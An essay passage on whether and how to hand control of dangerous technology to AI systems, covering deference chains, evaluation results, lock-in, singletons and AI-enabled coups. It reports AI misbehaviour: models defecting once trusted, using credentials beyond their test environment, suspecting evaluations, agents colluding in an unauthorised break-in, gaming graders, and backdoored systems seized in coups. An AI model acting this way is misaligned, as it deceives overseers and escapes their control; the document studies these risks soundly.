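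A chain like this can break without anyone noticing. Clymer gives the example of an AI that decides to do its six-month tasks safely and then defect when someone asks it to create its successor, so its record would be perfect until then. He thinks researchers might be able to detect such a thought. He also suggests using varied AI systems that are likely to fail in different ways, so that they can notice and repair one another's faults. But systems that learned from the same data, or from one another, may share a flaw and all overlook it.

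Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI that might be misaligned, published Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. Greenblatt argues that if the first trusted systems are good enough, they will make their successors better aligned and wiser than themselves, and small initial flaws will shrink with each generation. He calls this the "Basin of Good Deference", because a ball that starts anywhere inside a basin rolls towards the bottom. He is fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how hard it is to build systems good enough to start inside it.

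An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that each generation gets better at passing on its alignment. If every generation has a 1% chance of failing to do so, a chain of twenty generations has an 82% chance of holding, and a chain that never ends will certainly break. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the chain has a 98% chance of holding, however long it gets. As with the hazard rate, a chain is safe in the long run only if the risks across all generations add up to a finite total.

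The trustworthiness of AI systems also has to keep pace with their abilities. Greenblatt worries that making AI more trustworthy might take far more work than making it more capable. He would therefore hand the job to systems only slightly more capable than it requires, and no smarter than top human experts, because less capable systems are easier to check and less likely to be plotting. He guesses that, from a good start and with a lead of perhaps a month over other projects, they would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks. But his post mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with deliberate deception, which he considers a large part of the difficulty.

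### What the evidence showed in late 2026

Current systems are nowhere near meeting these conditions. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced AI, assessed Anthropic's claim that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

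This is reassuring about 2026, but it gives little support for handing AI systems the job of keeping the world safe. An AI system that guarded the world's weapons would have to be very capable, so the main reason for thinking that today's models are safe, their limited capability, would no longer apply.

Results from tests of behaviour are more mixed. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that in a deliberately weakened test environment, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Developers can evidently improve behaviour a lot in a short time, though a rate of 3.1% would be alarming in anyone trusted to launch nuclear weapons. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release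 version of Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can suspect a test and still behave well for good reasons, so the 96% isn't evidence of bad intentions, but it does make good behaviour less informative. Tests can still catch misaligned systems. If such a system behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and misbehaved in half of the remaining 4% of cases, a hundred independent tests would have an 87% chance of catching it at least once. The more serious problem is that no test can fully imitate a handover. A system might behave well for years only because it is never sure whether anyone is checking, then misbehave once it receives real authority and becomes sure that no one is.

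Using AI systems to watch each other also looks harder after July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The case shows that large numbers of AI agents can join in the same misconduct. However, these agents came from one company and had not been appointed as guards, whereas Plan A's monitors come from rival developers.

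Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His forecast is one expert's judgment. But if this account of training is right, it especially undermines the case for giving AI the job of keeping the world safe, because a system trained to satisfy graders will look most trustworthy to the people deciding whether to trust it.

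### Handing over too early, or never

Handing control to AI systems that turn out to be misaligned could itself be an irrecoverable catastrophe, because the systems would already control the weapons and people might have no way to take them back. A handover trades the ongoing risk of leaving people in charge (a state risk) for the one-time risk of making the change (a transition risk).

The more dangerous it is to wait, the more risk is worth accepting in a handover to AI. Suppose an agreement to hold AI back has a 50% chance of failing within ten years, and a failure has a 30% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Each year of waiting then carries about a 2% risk of existential catastrophe. If research cuts the chance of a handover going wrong by a tenth each year, the total risk is lowest when people hand over once that chance has fallen to about 17%. If the agreement were ten times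 as durable, they should wait until it had fallen to about 2%. These figures assume that a successful handover removes the danger completely. They still show that most of the case for an early handover comes from the weakness of human agreements, so making agreements last longer also makes it safer to postpone the handover.

Refusing a handover leaves people with a continued risk of war, error and cheating, and might not even keep them in charge. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, for a responsible company that is only one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. They expect that in practice companies won't choose a moment to hand over, but will keep people nominally in charge while the systems become too fast to follow, until the AI is making the decisions anyway. Greenblatt and Larsen think a deliberate,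 well-prepared handover would be safer than drifting into one.

They say that a rushed handover would arguably be most likely to end in a takeover by misaligned AI, even if the company follows their advice. The AI would also have to deal with rival projects, and they suggest options ranging from giving those rivals a working alignment method to sabotaging them. Sabotage would be a pivotal act in which the AI chooses the target. Plan A allows most of a decade for work that this company would have to do in months, so evidence that a rushed handover is reckless doesn't settle whether a slow one would be.

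### Would a veto stay a veto?

The sovereignty layer would have to be larger than the nuclear example suggests. Existing missiles are few, large and already under guard, so an AI could block a launch without much information about anything else. But a leader who can't use those missiles may build others that the AI doesn't control. To make its veto effective, the AI would need information about every weapons factory. To prevent an engineered pandemic, it would need information about what happens in every laboratory, and its job would begin to resemble the surveillance in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon.

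The hard cases in the table support the same conclusion. An AI that must recognise a coup has to decide who the lawful president is. In 1922 the political theorist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, an emergency in which normal rules stop applying. By that definition the AI would be sovereign from the first day, however rarely it intervened, and Alexander more or less admits this in his name for the layer. Elected leaders would govern within limits they could not set or test.

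One reply is that an aligned AI wouldn't want to extend its role. Alexander says that people would keep the policy layer because the systems are fully aligned. This is a fair point, but it leaves alignment as the only protection for human self-government. A constitution normally guards against bad office-holders by giving someone else the power to stop them.

Forethought defends giving AI far more power than a veto. It argues that on several plausible moral views, a way of making decisions is good if the decisions are good, whether or not people vote on them. It also proposes a compromise in which humans keep the resources nearest to them, and so keep a part in the decisions they care about most. Many people will reject the first argument, and Sienicki and Sienicki define existential catastrophe to include a permanent loss of human agency, even if everyone lives well. Greenblatt would give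 AI less control. He wants it to manage the immediate dangers and remain correctable by some group of people or human institution. Humans would decide how to govern the Earth in the long run and what to do with the rest of the universe.

### Smaller handovers

A handover can happen in stages. Greenblatt describes partial versions in which people rely on AI for some tasks but keep others, such as strategy, until later systems are ready for them. These tasks require different levels of trust. An AI that can veto a nuclear launch but can't order one may fail to stop a war that people start, or may block a justified launch, but it can't start a nuclear war by itself. An AI that designs its own successors can cause an irrecoverable catastrophe with one hidden mistake. Governments could therefore try a narrow veto, with human officers still holding their launch keys, long before they let AI build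 its successors unsupervised. The veto would have to apply equally to both sides, and the AI would have to have no other access to the weapons.

Making the veto reversible is harder. The veto won't restrain a president who has decided to launch and can switch it off in an afternoon, but if nobody can ever switch it off, a mistake is permanent. Treaties and constitutions deal with a similar problem by requiring delays. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice from any country that wants to leave, and many constitutions allow amendments only after repeated votes. A veto that people could withdraw with a year's notice would stop a leader acting in panic or anger, while leaving the public free to change its mind.

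A notice period gives much less protection against a deceptive AI, which could spend the year making itself harder to remove. People would also have to keep the ability to manage without the system, with trained crews, separate communications and officials who still understood the weapons. That would be expensive, and it would look more wasteful with each year that passed without trouble. If they stopped paying for it, gradual disempowerment could follow even a cautious handover, because people might still have the right to take back control but no longer know how.

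## Would a low-risk state last, and what might it cost?

If people end the acute danger, whether by agreement, by handover or by force, whatever keeps them safe must then keep working for centuries, and few institutions have lasted that long. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century tried harder than most to make themselves permanent, but the main ones fell or softened within a lifetime. In an extract published by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether their short lives were "inherent or accidental". If a future government could remove the causes that ended earlier ones, either a safe order or a terrible one might last almost indefinitely.

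### Why past orders ended

| Cause | Example | What advanced AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler died | The Soviet state killed far fewer of its people after Stalin's death | Medicine could stop ageing, or a digital copy could go on ruling |
| Successors wanted something else | Deng Xiaoping moved Mao's China towards a market economy | Rulers could choose or copy their successors' values |
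| Soldiers or citizens rebelled | Romania's army changed sides in December 1989, and the regime fell | AI soldiers and police would obey whoever designed them |
| Outsiders intervened | Germany's enemies ended Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich in under thirteen years | One power could dominate, or defence could become too strong for anyone to conquer anyone |
| Values drifted | Children grew up with different beliefs from their parents | People could choose the preferences of new minds |
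| Inventions and disasters upset plans | Printing helped Protestants break the Catholic Church's hold on Europe | Forecasting would improve, and eventually little would remain to invent |

Some of these causes reinforced each other. Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime survives only if its next leaders still believe in it. Isolating them from foreign ideas would help preserve that belief, but an isolated country falls behind its rivals. He concludes that the great dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals.

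A reader replied that Egypt had kept such a system for thousands of years with little outside pressure. But Egypt went through some thirty dynasties and several collapses, so its style of government lasted but no particular regime did.

### How AI could hold an order in place

The fullest account of how this could change is *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run future has gone from very uncertain to much less uncertain, even if society keeps changing in other ways. *What is lock-in* summarises a simpler version that Riedel gave earlier, in which the values of an AGI singleton are locked in if they never change. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world with one highest decision-making authority.

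MacAskill retells the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines that one power dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants to preserve a constitution for ever. It could proceed like this:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution in detail and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this AGI the means. The AGI might run the country, or every military and police AI might obey the constitution, refer doubtful cases to the AGI and stop anyone from building systems that don't.
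3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads an original copy to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

Storing the copies is the easy part, because machines can compare digital files and repair them exactly. Suppose there are eleven copies, and each has an independent 1% chance of damage every year. Once a year, machines replace any copy that differs from the majority. Even if damaged copies all change in the same way, the original is lost only if at least six go wrong in one year. The chance of that is

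$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{11-k} \approx 4.4\times 10^{-10}$$

or about 0.04% over a million years. With only three copies, the original would last about 3,400 years on average. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution with most of the world's economic and military power behind it could pursue the same agenda for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

MacAskill adds several other mechanisms. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Rulers could also design citizens who approve of them, which would make surveillance unnecessary. People might even alter their own minds irreversibly, as a zealot might by choosing a faith that no evidence could shake.

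None of this has to exist when a government first takes power. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for twenty more, then forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". But if each of these terms carries a 10% risk of losing power, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten of them, or about 10,000 years, and no chance of lasting for ever. For it to have any chance, the risk has to shrink fast enough from one term to the next, just as the risk of catastrophe must.

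### Would it really hold?

One objection is that history has never stopped changing. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but history will settle only if the mechanisms work, and there are reasons to doubt some of them.

A government can lock in its constitution only if it can align an AGI by giving it a lasting goal. A misaligned AGI might still lock in goals of its own. Copying doesn't solve this problem, because it also preserves any mistakes in the original.

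The periodic check also has a weakness, because an original copy reloaded after 100,000 years would have no information about the world at that time. It would have to either rely on briefings from the systems it is supposed to check or learn about the world itself, which might change it. Several originals with separate sources of information would be harder to fool, but they would still have to apply old words to situations that no founder imagined.

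Copying a ruler would not necessarily produce loyal officials either. If every member of the Politburo had been a copy of Stalin, none would have trusted the others and each would have wanted to be in charge. Obedient AI would avoid this problem, so the most durable dictatorship might have a single human ruler and only AI officials.

These objections are stronger against an order that lasts a million years than against one that lasts a thousand. MacAskill isn't certain of lock-in either. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

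### One authority or several?

A singleton would prevent wars between great powers and races to build dangerous technology. It could also enforce a ban everywhere, so nobody could move a forbidden laboratory to a more permissive country. But its mistakes would also apply everywhere, and the people it harmed could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* objects. One of Caplan's readers suggested that a would-be despot in a world state would at least lack foreign enemies, a favourite excuse for emergency powers, but domestic enemies can serve the same purpose, as they did for Stalin and Pol Pot.

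When several powers balance each other, people can move from one to another and compare their own government with others. But the powers could go to war, and a single careless one could release a pathogen that kills everyone. Suppose each of three powers independently has a 20% chance of becoming permanently bad and a 1% chance per century of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that all three become bad is only 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single world government with the same odds, but the risk of catastrophe rises from 1% to about 3% per century. In practice the bad powers might conquer the good ones, so the protection against tyranny would be weaker than this.

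A balance can also end when one member pulls ahead. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. The United States might use that lead to lock rivals out of space, and possibly to undermine nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the country to build the capability but not use it. Rivals would have to decide how much to trust that restraint.

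Treaties enforced by AI might make a balance of power more durable. MacAskill suggests that two countries could align all their military and police AI with the same treaty, and each could inspect the other's systems to confirm it. If a president then ordered the military to break the treaty, its AI wouldn't carry out the order. This would remove the main weakness of ordinary treaties, which last only while governments choose to keep them. But inspectors would need to identify an AI system's goals reliably and be sure that neither country had a hidden army. Nobody can do the first yet, and the second becomes harder as factories need fewer workers, because fewer people could reveal that a hidden army was being built.

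A treaty that no member could break or leave would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, though one with a narrow scope. This may be the most attractive form of either a treaty or a singleton. Countries could share an unbreakable rule against engineered plagues, for example, and remain rivals in everything else. But the scope would be hard to keep narrow, because the enforcing AI would have to judge what counts as a breach.

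A singleton might also arise without anyone choosing it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), which Forethought published as work in progress, argues that if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it could become the world's government in practice. It therefore argues that a project run by a coalition of democracies would be better than one run by a company or a single state, because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed voting weight, so that none could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. This first arrangement would be temporary, with a binding promise to renegotiate it after a set number of years.

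The precedent for that last idea is Intelsat, the satellite organisation. It began in 1964 under interim terms, which its members replaced in the early 1970s. But Intelsat's members could have launched their own satellites if the negotiations had failed. Countries outside an all-powerful AGI project would have no such alternative, and the project's members might not want to reopen terms that suited them. The promise to renegotiate would be more credible if the project's AI systems refused to work for the coalition after the deadline, provided it couldn't retrain them first.

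### When the wrong regime is permanent

Measures that stop people from bringing back an old danger may also stop them from correcting moral mistakes. A world government that had locked in the moral opinions of 1700 would probably have protected slavery. People may be making equally serious mistakes now, and they can't keep those mistakes out of a constitution without knowing what they are. MacAskill worries that designing new minds could make such mistakes harder to correct even without a dictator, if moral progress depends on each generation starting with somewhat different views.

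Caplan took the danger of a bad regime seriously before advanced AI made one look more practical. In a passage that Econlib (2008) reproduced, he gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He warned that exaggerated fears of doom might be used to justify creating one, but admitted that he had never lost sleep over the possibility. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours says it thinks the risk is much lower. According to a forum overview, *Stable totalitarianism*, the obstacles include having to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside rivals and internal opponents.

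AI could make it easier to seize power from inside a country. A coup has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could replace them with AI systems. The group might control the only access to the best systems, or secretly train widely used ones to be loyal to it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the fastest version a "snap coup", in which someone uses a hidden backdoor to take control of a superintelligence and then uses it to take over the state. So even a country that had won the race to superintelligence and feared no foreign power could be taken over by one of its own engineers.

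Power could also become concentrated more slowly, without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading company or country could make a temporary advantage permanent by filing huge numbers of patents or shaping international rules while it has the influence to do so. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

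Democracies already have some of the tools needed for repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that those in democracies shared features that help authoritarian rule, including merged databases, heavy reliance on automation and gaps in oversight. The systems didn't have to be very advanced or accurate. So if a decent government built a preventive policing system to stop a catastrophe, later governments could use it for repression.

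### How much safety is worth the risk?

An invented choice shows how the two dangers trade off. In an open world, the risk of existential catastrophe is 1% a century. In a guarded world, one regime cuts it to 0.01%, but there is a 20% chance that the regime is bad and stays bad for ever. Let a good century be worth 1 and a century under the bad regime be worth *b*, which may be negative. Over *T* centuries, the expected values are

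$$V_{\text{open}}=\sum_{k=1}^{T}0.99^k,\qquad V_{\text{guarded}}=(0.8+0.2b)\sum_{k=1}^{T}0.9999^k$$

| World | Value over 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 10,000 centuries | Centuries until the guarded world is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 9.5 | 63 | 99 | |
| Guarded, bad regime half as good (*b* = 0.5) | 9.0 | 90 | 5,700 | 21 |
| Guarded, bad regime worthless (*b* = 0) | 8.0 | 80 | 5,100 | 46 |
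| Guarded, bad regime as bad as a good century is good (*b* = −1) | 6.0 | 60 | 3,800 | 113 |
| Guarded, bad regime five times worse than that (*b* = −5) | −2.0 | −20 | −1,300 | Never |

Over ten centuries, the open world is better in every case. It has a 90% chance of surviving that long, so the guarded world's extra safety is too small a benefit to justify a one in five chance of tyranny. Over 10,000 centuries, the open world is almost certain to perish, so the guarded world is better if the tyranny it risks would be merely worthless. But if *b* is below about −4, the guarded world is worse over any period. Someone who thinks a permanent dictator might torture people on a huge scale, which MacAskill considers a real possibility, could therefore care a great deal about the distant future and still reject the guarded world.

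The comparison also assumes that the open world never gets safer. If its risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, as in Ord's example, the open world would be worth about 9,000 over 10,000 centuries, more than any version of the guarded world. A permanent guardian is worth considering only if people can't bring the risk down by other means.

The result changes even more if the regime can be replaced. Suppose a bad regime has a 5% chance each century of giving way to a good one that keeps the world just as safe. The bad regime would then last about twenty centuries on average, and the worst case in the table would rise from −1,300 to about 6,300.

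Anything that lets people remove a government may also let them remove its safeguards. If a bad regime would have zero value rather than negative value, the ability to replace it is worth having over 10,000 centuries only if the risk of catastrophe rises to no more than about 0.016% a century. If a century under the regime would be five times as bad as a good century is good, people should accept a reversible guardian with any risk up to about 0.8% a century, because their best alternative is the open world.

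### Safe, with the options still open

Ord and MacAskill propose making the world safe first and leaving its final aims undecided. Their "long reflection" is a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. It resembles the stable period at the start of MIRI's argument. MacAskill now treats it as one version of viatopia, his name for a state from which society could steer itself towards a near-best future. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares people aiming for it to lost travellers who don't know their destination but can see that they should climb to higher ground.

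He offers it as an alternative to two approaches. Utopianism designs the ideal society in advance and has a bad record. Solving urgent problems one at a time helps little when many huge problems arrive together. He told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what the ideal society looks like.

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill lists some equivalents for a society:

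- plenty of material goods
- advanced science and technology
- ways of cooperating that prevent war and other contests in which everyone loses
- trade that leaves all sides better off
- very little risk of catastrophe

He adds conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep a wide range of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time and make decisions in ways that help people get what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. The list is provisional, and the conditions can conflict. Stability requires some lock-in, at least of the rules that keep other options open. A society that locked in the wrong rules for debate might never discover its mistake.

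Someone would also have to make everyone wait. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we" in such proposals, arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to have the discussion and that the rest can't agree. People wouldn't need to agree on the final aim at the start, but they would need to agree not to act on any aim yet. Only a singleton or a very strong treaty could enforce that, and whoever ran it would have reasons to keep extending the wait. A fixed end date would limit this, but it might force a decision before people were ready.

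Space settlement makes enforcement harder, because a single group that refused to wait could decide the outcome for everyone. MacAskill estimates that the energy the sun emits in minutes or hours could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies. If star systems are easy to defend, the first to arrive would keep them. The waiting society would have to control every launch, and it could never recall a probe that had escaped.

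Competition on Earth would create similar pressure. In *Viatopia and Buy-In* (2025), Jordan Arel accepts that a country that adopted viatopia alone might become uncompetitive, and so expects viatopia to need international cooperation.

Arel is more hopeful that people would want it. He thinks most people are content once their main needs are met, so a rich society could restrain dangerous technology without making anyone miserable. He also hopes that the leading AI companies will be sympathetic, partly because many of their leaders endorsed a set of principles for beneficial AI in 2017. That endorsement is weak evidence, because the same companies have raced each other ever since, and Arel allows that competition may be overriding their good intentions. Contentment could also be a problem, because people who have everything they want may tolerate a long reflection without taking part, which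 would leave its conclusions to a small number of enthusiasts.

Another of the newsletter's readers asked whether an aligned superintelligence would be much better than humans at answering these questions. It might shorten the wait. At the 10,000-fold speed in Arbital's example, it could do two centuries of thinking in a week. If moral questions have answers that any good enough reasoner would find, most of a long wait might be unnecessary. But developers would first have to decide what the system should count as a good answer, and an error there could shape everything that followed. If the answers depend partly on what people would choose after thinking it over, the system could explain the options, but billions of people would still need more than a week to make their own choices.

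Some proposals would never reach a final answer. Arel describes Owen Cotton-Barratt's idea of "ongoing reflection", in which people make each large decision carefully as it arises and keep reviewing their course. This would avoid making everything depend on one answer, but the safeguards against irreversible mistakes would have to work for ever, including against people who had grown tired of them.
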